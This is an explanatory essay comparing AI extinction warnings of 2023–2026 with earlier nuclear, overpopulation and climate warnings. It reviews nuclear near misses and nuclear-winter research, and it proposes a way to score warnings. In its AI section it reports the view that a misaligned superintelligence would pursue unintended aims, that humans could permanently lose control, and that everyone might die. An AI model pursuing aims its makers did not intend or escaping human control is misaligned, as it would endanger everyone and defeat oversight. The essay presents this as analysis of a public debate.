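# AI extinction warnings compared with nuclear, climate and overpopulation warnings

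## What did the four warnings say, and how can they be judged?

An extinction warning is a public claim that some human activity could kill everyone. Physicists and philosophers began making this claim about nuclear weapons soon after 1945. In later decades, other scientists warned of famine from overpopulation and of a warming climate. Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence have warned that it too could cause human extinction. People who believe the AI warnings often cite the earlier ones as dangers that governments took seriously and partly contained, while sceptics cite them as predicted catastrophes that never happened.

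Neither side can use the record without knowing what the writers claimed. Some warned of extinction, some of the collapse of civilisation, meaning a breakdown of states, trade and food supply that leaves survivors, and some of mass death that civilisation would survive.

### The founding texts

Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it a week before he died, and nine other scientists also signed. They were alarmed by the American hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll the year before, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The manifesto explained that a bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and that these sink back as dust or rain over an area nobody could then estimate. The signatories thought the world might recover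 from the loss of London, New York and Moscow in a few centuries, but that fallout from many bombs might "put an end to the human race". They acknowledged that the experts who had spoken out were unsure, writing that "None of them will say that the worst results are certain." Their warning gave no date and was conditional on a war with many hydrogen bombs. They proposed giving up war altogether, because they expected any ban on the bombs to break down once fighting began.

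In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, made the fullest case that nuclear war could cause human extinction. Besides fallout, he warned of dust that would cool the Earth's surface and of damage to the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Schell admitted that nobody could know whether these effects together would kill everyone. He argued that people were still morally obliged to treat possible extinction as they would treat certain extinction, because humanity would get no second chance. Much of the later writing on AI makes the same kind of argument, though Schell was writing about weapons that already existed in the tens of thousands.

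Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) differs in making an unconditional prediction of mass death, with a number and a decade. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes governments now began. The book was conditional about what would come afterwards. Ehrlich wanted population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed, to prevent something worse. He also sketched scenarios that included nuclear war, but as possibilities rather than forecasts.

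James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, claimed much less when he testified to a United States Senate committee on 23 June 1988. He said that the Earth was warmer than at any time in the instrumental record, that he was 99% confident the warming was a real trend and not natural variation, and that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to make summer heatwaves more likely. He then showed what a climate model projected under three scenarios for future emissions, which were assumptions, not forecasts. Emissions grew ever faster in the first, grew more slowly in the second, and were cut steeply by 2000 in the third. He did not mention extinction, collapse or mass death. Other people later made such claims about the climate, and Hansen should not be judged by their record.

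The AI warning has two very different founding texts. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and researchers had signed it, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no mechanism, probability or date, which is presumably why so many people were willing to sign it. The comparison with older dangers drew immediate criticism. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted by Salon, called the extinction claim "BS" and named global warming and nuclear weapons as the real risks.

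In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California warn about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. They hold that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, it will pursue aims its makers did not intend (a problem called misalignment), and everyone on Earth will die as a result. They decline to say when this would happen, and they call for an international halt to the work. Of the warnings compared here, theirs is the most absolute about the outcome, but it applies only if someone builds such a system.

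### How the AI warning reached a mass public

Until the autumn of 2026, the argument over AI extinction was one among specialists that occasionally made headlines. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months of them at Anthropic, and he gave up his shares when he left. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is done under, though not fake. He also said that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster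 if they stop.

A resignation by a junior researcher might have sunk within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was still employed there, replied that Coxon was right. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, printed his words: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that the more senior the employee, the greater the worry. (Russell and his co-signatories had reported the same of their experts in 1955: "the men who know most are the most gloomy".)

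Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but little in it was new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, had already put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Newspapers call all these figures p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but they do not all refer to the same outcome. Amodei's phrase covers many outcomes short of extinction, as does the warning Axios quoted from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week. He expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and in that case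 "most people could die".

Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the senator's proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. After the resignation, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, collected their ideas, including a compulsory "kill switch", a select committee and a special session, and found that Republican leaders were in no hurry to take up any of them. Some Democrats were also unpersuaded, and one senior committee member told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

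On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* likened to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

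President Trump took the opposite line at first. In a mid-September post he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites the post alongside a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. On 22 September he declared that the United States would go on racing for the lead (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later he signed an accord with AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On the same day he ordered the term "Artificial Intelligence" replaced with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order causes some confusion because the people giving the warnings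 use that word for a system nobody has yet built.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed the ones that followed in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Three serious bills are before Congress, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

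Critics have mostly questioned the speakers' motives. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a similar case in the business press, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, added that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. The charge fits some speakers better than others. When Hubinger wrote, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, whereas Coxon had given up his stake and said he was leaving the industry. A speaker's interest in being believed is a reason to check the claim, but it cannot show that the claim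 is false.

Two other critics criticized the warning's content. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected extinction by 2030 outright, while defending Coxon against personal attacks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that Coxon is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but a much weaker one on some of the subjects they are thinking about, a distinction most coverage missed. The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objecting to the assumption that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He argued that the real dispute is over how the industry frames the question, not over anyone's estimate of the probability.

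### How to score a warning

VandeHei and Allen took the Anthropic warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That may be true of the warnings as a whole, but a reader can appraise the parts of a warning separately. The mechanism is the chain of causes that is supposed to lead to the harm, such as fallout, hunger, trapped heat or a misaligned machine. The size is how much harm is predicted, and the date is when, if the author gave one. The condition is what has to happen, or fail to happen, first.

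| Warning | Size | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Possible extinction | None | War with many hydrogen bombs |
| Schell, 1982 | Possible extinction | None | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Mass death, hundreds of millions | 1970s | None for the first famines |
| Hansen, 1988 | Warming and more heatwaves | Already under way | Amount depends on emissions |
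| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Risk of extinction | None | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction, close to certain | None | Someone builds superintelligence with present methods |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction, above 10% | Within a decade | None stated |

Each part can then receive one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if events went as its author said. It is *overstated* if the harm came later or was milder than the author said, or did not come at all. It is *averted* if action prevented the harm, and *untested* if events have not yet shown whether it is right. One warning may receive several verdicts, which a single overall grade would hide.

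An earthquake forecast shows why, and it is a simpler case because nobody could have prevented the earthquake. Moderate earthquakes had struck the Parkfield section of California's San Andreas fault about every 22 years since 1857. In 1985, American seismologists forecast another of about magnitude 6, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck that section in September 2004. The forecast was right about the mechanism and the size, but the earthquake came more than a decade late. Anyone who dismissed the whole forecast in 1995 because the date had passed, and built there as a result, would have made an expensive mistake.

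Warnings about human dangers are harder to score because people respond to them. A conditional warning is a claim that harm will follow unless something is done, so a later absence of harm does not by itself refute it. The first step is to check whether the condition held. Nobody has fought a war with many hydrogen bombs, so the manifesto's claim about extinction remains untested after seventy years. Whether such a war was ever as likely as people feared has to be judged separately. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning will also remain untested for as long as nobody builds the AI they describe.

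A self-defeating prophecy, by contrast, is a prediction that fails because people believed it and acted to prevent the outcome. Its author may have stated no condition. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 that making a prediction public can change the events it predicts. His example was Karl Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers, which encouraged labour organising that helped to keep their misery from deepening as fast.

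Someone whose predicted disaster never happened can always say that the warning worked. But it may have been a false alarm, a warning of a danger that would not have materialised even if nobody had acted. In both cases there was a warning and then no disaster, so calling the disaster "averted" requires evidence that the harm was on its way and that what people did acted on its cause. Defenders of warnings most often cite the damage to the ozone layer, which governments moved to halt by treaty in 1987.

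Warnings stated as probabilities are also harder to test, and this affects Hubinger's most. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an onlooker considers them equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the onlooker's confidence in the first person should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. A decade without extinction would therefore be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, whereas a 1970s without the disaster he predicted would have refuted Ehrlich's. Waiting cannot settle a claim like Hubinger's for anyone who survives, so its credibility depends almost entirely on the evidence for the mechanism.

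## Was the danger of nuclear war exaggerated?

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto described what would follow a war with many hydrogen bombs. Some well-informed people said that such a war was coming, and John Mueller (2018) collected a number of their predictions in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. Mueller, an American political scientist, has argued since the 1980s that both hawks and doves exaggerate the bomb's importance. His list starts with Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. The strategist Herman Kahn judged that an arms race without controls was "most unlikely" to go on for decades without disaster.

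The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists in December 1960 that it was a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Mueller leaves out Snow's condition. Snow said that either governments accepted the risks of an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, or the arms race would speed up, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of the bombs would then go off. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing except underground, but the arms race went on, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. So most of Snow's condition held, and he was right about China, but his main prediction was overstated, because by 1970 no nuclear bomb had gone off in war or by accident.

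In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international politics, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war. "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it," he added, in a passage that Mueller quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He gave no date but said that the international system was too unstable to survive for long. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up without a war between the superpowers.

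Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were also too high. John F. Kennedy said during the 1960 presidential campaign that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1964 election. Five had tested a bomb by that election, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may partly explain why there are not more, though Mueller thinks most governments found the weapons expensive, provocative and of little use.

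No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Mueller concludes that "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated."

### How much does the absence of war prove?

There are many possibilities between Mueller's two. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

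| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, humanity would have been extremely lucky to go 80 years without one, so the record is strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain within a decade or two. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been slightly less than half. Someone who started out thinking 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now consider 0.1% about twice as likely as 1%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the risk is 1% a year. If it is, and stays at that level, a nuclear war within the next 80 years is more likely than not.

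The risk was not the same every year. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three and there was no danger in any other year, the chance of reaching the present without a war would be 67%, the same as with a steady risk of 0.5% a year. The peace since 1962 is therefore consistent with the world having come very close to war that year.

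The historical record cannot rule out most published estimates. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) mentions guesses of 1% and 0.01% for the annual chance that humanity wipes itself out. In 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers averaged about 29%. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence against their estimates, because on average they had considered that outcome more likely than an attack.

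In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 8% among the specialists and 4% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.1% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over the period. Both groups thought extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was much less likely, with the specialists putting the chance at 0.55% and the superforecasters at 0.074%. All these figures are opinions, because there are too few past nuclear wars to calculate a frequency.

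The risk of extinction is even harder to estimate from experience. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of such a war from their history is some evidence about how likely it was. But suppose a thousand planets each had a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another thousand had a 0.1% risk. After 80 years, people would still be alive on about 450 of the more dangerous planets and 920 of the safer ones. Survivors on both kinds of planet would have a record of 80 years without an extinction, so they couldn't use that record to work out which kind they lived on.

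Some philosophers object that being alive is itself evidence of a lower risk. In John Leslie's example, a man who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people on an inhabited planet should bet that it is one of the safer ones, since about two-thirds of inhabited planets are. But a population that has lasted 80 years has little reason to feel safe on either view, because its survival favours the lower risk by only two to one if the objectors are right, the same ratio as for ordinary nuclear war, and favours neither risk if they are wrong.

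### Why did the war not come?

Peace alone settles little, so scholars have argued about its causes. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known academic defender of nuclear deterrence, believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace. Governments start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and they often miscalculate, as several did in 1914. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made that mistake almost impossible, because if even a few of the victim's warheads survived a first strike, the attacker would lose cities worth far more than anything it could win. In 1983 he and Robert Art concluded that the chance of war between the two blocs was "practically nil". Mueller quotes this passage in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* to dispute the reason they gave. If Waltz was right, people were correct to be terrified of nuclear war, and their leaders' terror helped to prevent it, which would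 make the predictions of war close to self-defeating prophecies.

Mueller agrees that the chance of war was tiny but doesn't attribute this to nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who had lived through it wanted another. The two countries able to start one were the war's main winners, each dominant in its own sphere. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Both sides also believed that a small war could grow into a huge one, with or without nuclear weapons. Stalin knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives while it was fighting Germany and Japan. Even if he had overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the United States from mobilising for a long war.

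The obvious objection to Mueller's argument is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replies that Germany and Japan wanted territory and that no comparable power was dissatisfied after 1945. His answer is reasonable for the Cold War, but it makes peace depend on who governs the major powers.

In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller added that public fear had never followed the size of the arsenals. American publishers brought out fewer than 16 books on nuclear issues from 1977 to 1980 and 80 in 1983 alone, although the big growth in missile forces had come a decade earlier. When the Cold War ended, the fear almost vanished, although thousands of warheads remained. Mueller takes this as a sign that the fear was irrational. But by his own theory, wars come from political conflict rather than weapons, so people who worried more when relations were bad were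 responding to a real increase in danger.

Waltz and Mueller both explain why no sane leader would choose a nuclear war, but they say less about how one might begin without anyone choosing it. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examines accidents in the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan argued that such failures are normal in complicated systems whose parts react quickly to one another, and that a safety device can cause an accident, as the alarm nearly did here.

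Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, argues that some crises ended well for reasons nobody controlled, and that people who credit good management are learning a false lesson. Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument in her reply to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, comparing continued reliance on nuclear weapons to Russian roulette.

### How close were the near misses?

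A near miss is good evidence for the luck account only if little else stood between the incident and a war. The two most frequently cited cases differ greatly in this respect.

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack broke the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The American sailors hunting the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 24 October the State Department sent Moscow notice that the navy would drop small, harmless charges to signal submarines to surface, but the Soviet captains say they never received it.

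American destroyers dropped such charges around one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then consulted a political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and decided to surface. Burr and Blanton called this account controversial in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), because the other submarine captains did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order.

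Witnesses later described a second dangerous moment, after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2022) that American aircraft flew low over B-59, shining searchlights and firing guns, and that Savitsky thought the war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called the captain back. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that two other officers on board also remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo, though in that version preparations had begun before Arkhipov stopped them.

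In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov did not mention his own part or any order to fire. He said only that a captain in Savitsky's position could instinctively have dived and taken the gunfire to mean war. All these stories became public more than thirty years after the event, and the witnesses disagree on important points. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire. On B-130, another of the submarines, a security officer told the captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons of its own, but nobody can say whether the fighting would have spread from the sea to cities. When Blanton said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world", he was assuming several things that are uncertain.

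B-59 is nevertheless strong evidence that luck played a part. Deterrence works on people who think war can still be avoided, and Savitsky seems to have believed for a few minutes that it had already started. Neither government knew what was happening on board, and the signals officer was in the captain's way by chance, not because of any safety procedure. The story stayed secret for decades, so Waltz and Mueller could not have taken it into account when they wrote in the 1980s. There may be other incidents like it in closed archives.

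The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is more famous and probably less worrying. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the alarm sounded early on 26 September at a missile-warning centre outside Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. Relations with the West were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov's computers showed one American missile on its way, then four more. The ground radars showed nothing, and Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches.

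Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* repeats the popular claim that the incident "nearly led to nuclear war". Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, calling it the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war. Both judgements assume that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles in response to a satellite warning. But the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because its geography left too little time to do anything else. At least three more command centres would have examined the alarm before it reached the political leadership.

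The most drastic step the General Staff could have taken was to issue a preliminary command, which, as Chatham House explains, would have unlocked the chain of command and made it ready for a launch order. Even then, Soviet commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure. A preliminary command at such a tense time would have made any further mistake more dangerous, but several other people would have had a chance to catch the error if he had missed it.

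Neither case is enough to estimate the probability of nuclear war, but together they suggest that the precautions usually worked and that the outcome depended partly on chance at least once. Some of the precautions existed because people were afraid. After the 1983 alarm, for example, Soviet programmers rewrote the software to filter out the kind of reflections that had caused it. Mueller himself accepts that a healthy appreciation of the danger improved strategy and safety practices. To that extent, people averted part of the danger, and it would be wrong to call all of it a false alarm.

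### Arsenals, treaties and the Doomsday Clock in 2026

Tegmark distinguishes how much destruction a nuclear war would cause from how likely one is in a given year. The potential destruction has fallen a long way. The world had around 63,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and about 16,000 by 2015, and the Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 12,200 in 2025. Reagan and Gorbachev, who began the deep cuts, both gave some of the credit to the scientists who had warned of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause. James Lewis calls the idea of extinction by AI "nonsense" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, but he considers nuclear war the one technological danger that did threaten humanity's existence, and he credits disarmament with reducing it.

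Fewer warheads do not necessarily make a war less likely. Tegmark points out that as missiles became more accurate, a surprise attack on the other side's missile silos became more practical. A submarine near the coast can hit most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, which leaves leaders very little time to check a warning. In 2015 about 4,000 weapons were ready for launch within minutes.

Arms control has meanwhile gone backwards. New START, the last major treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published a few days earlier, also cited China's growing arsenal, a possible return to American nuclear testing, and three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear-armed states.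 A separate treaty banning nuclear weapons has 74 ratifications, according to *Egyre gyorsabban ketyeg a Végítélet-óra, leszerelés helyett új nukleáris fegyverkezési verseny zajlik* (Gál, 2026), but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Gál also quotes Susi Snyder, of the campaign that won a Nobel prize for promoting that treaty, as saying that the question is when someone will use a nuclear weapon, not whether. Given enough time, that is true of any steady risk above zero. At 1% a year the average wait would be a century, and at 0.1% it would be a thousand years. Snyder's claim is consistent with both, so it is harder to refute than Snow's was but much less informative for a government.

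The Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close its experts judge humanity to be to catastrophe, which midnight represents. They moved it to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been, and it was still there when the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue came out. At the end of the Cold War it stood at 17 minutes, as the Associated Press noted in *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). The Clock does not measure the chance of nuclear war, and it now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody has evidence that the world is now about five times closer to catastrophe than it was on the night when Savitsky called for his torpedo, which is what the present setting would mean if taken literally.

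## Would a nuclear war bring a global winter?

The signatories of the 1955 manifesto feared that fallout would kill people far from the fighting. Since the early 1980s, the main argument that a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere has been that its smoke might cause a nuclear winter. If the theory is right, a war between two countries could starve people in many others.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

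The flash of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by breaking buildings and gas lines. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards in a tall column. Firestorms burned Hamburg in 1943 and Hiroshima in 1945.

The effect on climate depends on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher. As the soot spreads around the globe, less light reaches the ground, the surface cools, rainfall declines and crops fail.

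Scientists have observed most of these processes, but on a smaller scale or with different materials. Satellites have tracked wildfire smoke rising through the stratosphere as the sun heated it. Volcanoes provide a partial test of the cooling. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article for the general public, the astronomer Carl Sagan reported that his team's calculations of the cooling after major eruptions, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1 °C, and 1816 became known in Europe and America as the year without a summer.

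Nobody has measured how much soot would reach the stratosphere if many modern cities burned at once, because that has never happened. Nuclear tests don't provide that measurement either. Sagan pointed out in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that governments had spread their tests over many years and held them over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where they set no fires.

Researchers estimate the smoke by multiplying the area burned, the weight of fuel burned per unit of area, and the share of that fuel that becomes smoke. Sagan gave the figures for his team's main case, a war of 5,000 megatons. In that case, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and 1.1% of the fuel rose as smoke, or about 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burned 1.5 grams per square centimetre, and 3.6% rose as smoke, or about 124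 million tonnes, which was nine-tenths of the urban total.

Small errors in these figures compound. If each factor were half its assumed value, the total would fall from 137 million tonnes to 17 million, far below the 100 million that Sagan gave as the rough threshold for severe effects. If each were double, the total would exceed a billion tonnes.

### How the estimates changed

Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke in 1982, but they did not calculate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan calculated this in *Nuclear winter*, which appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983 and is usually called TTAPS after their initials. They found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In their model, even 100 megatons,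 less than 1% of the world's arsenals, produced severe cold when exploded over 100 city centres.

The one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the winds that carry smoke sideways and bring warmth from the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model and published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. They found that the weather would be more like autumn than winter. They wrote that the first theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" could be "relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability", but did not dismiss the danger to farming.

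The theory survived this, though later critics have often treated it as the end. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that improved models in the early 1990s still showed average land temperatures falling by 10 to 20 °C. Research then almost stopped, mainly because the Cold War had ended.

Research on the question resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that if 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, the world would cool by about 1.25 °C for several years and lose 10% of its rain and snow. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot. In that model, the world cooled by an average of 7 to 8 °C and was still 4 °C colder than normal a decade later. Land would cool more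 than the average because the oceans cool slowly. Tegmark notes that much of the main farmland of America, Europe, Russia and China would be about 20 °C colder for the first two summers.

The newer models predict less extreme cold than TTAPS did, but the cold lasts far longer. That could be worse for food supplies, because grain stores might cover one lost harvest but not five.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged the India–Pakistan result. They modeled the same war with the same climate model as a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues, which had found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and a maximum of 1.6 °C. Mills's team had assumed that the soot reached the upper atmosphere, but Reisner's team simulated the fires and the rising smoke. Much less soot reached the stratosphere in their simulations,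 and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of fires in the crowded cities of India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues trace the disagreement to how much fuel each side thought was available and whether a firestorm would form. The dispute is therefore mostly about the fires rather than what soot would do in the stratosphere. Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then ran its own simulations and found a larger effect on the climate than Reisner's team had, but a shorter-lived one than Mills's team had.

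Estimates of famine require more assumptions. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues calculated in 2020 that 5 million tonnes of soot would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) now gives about 6 billion deaths for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot.

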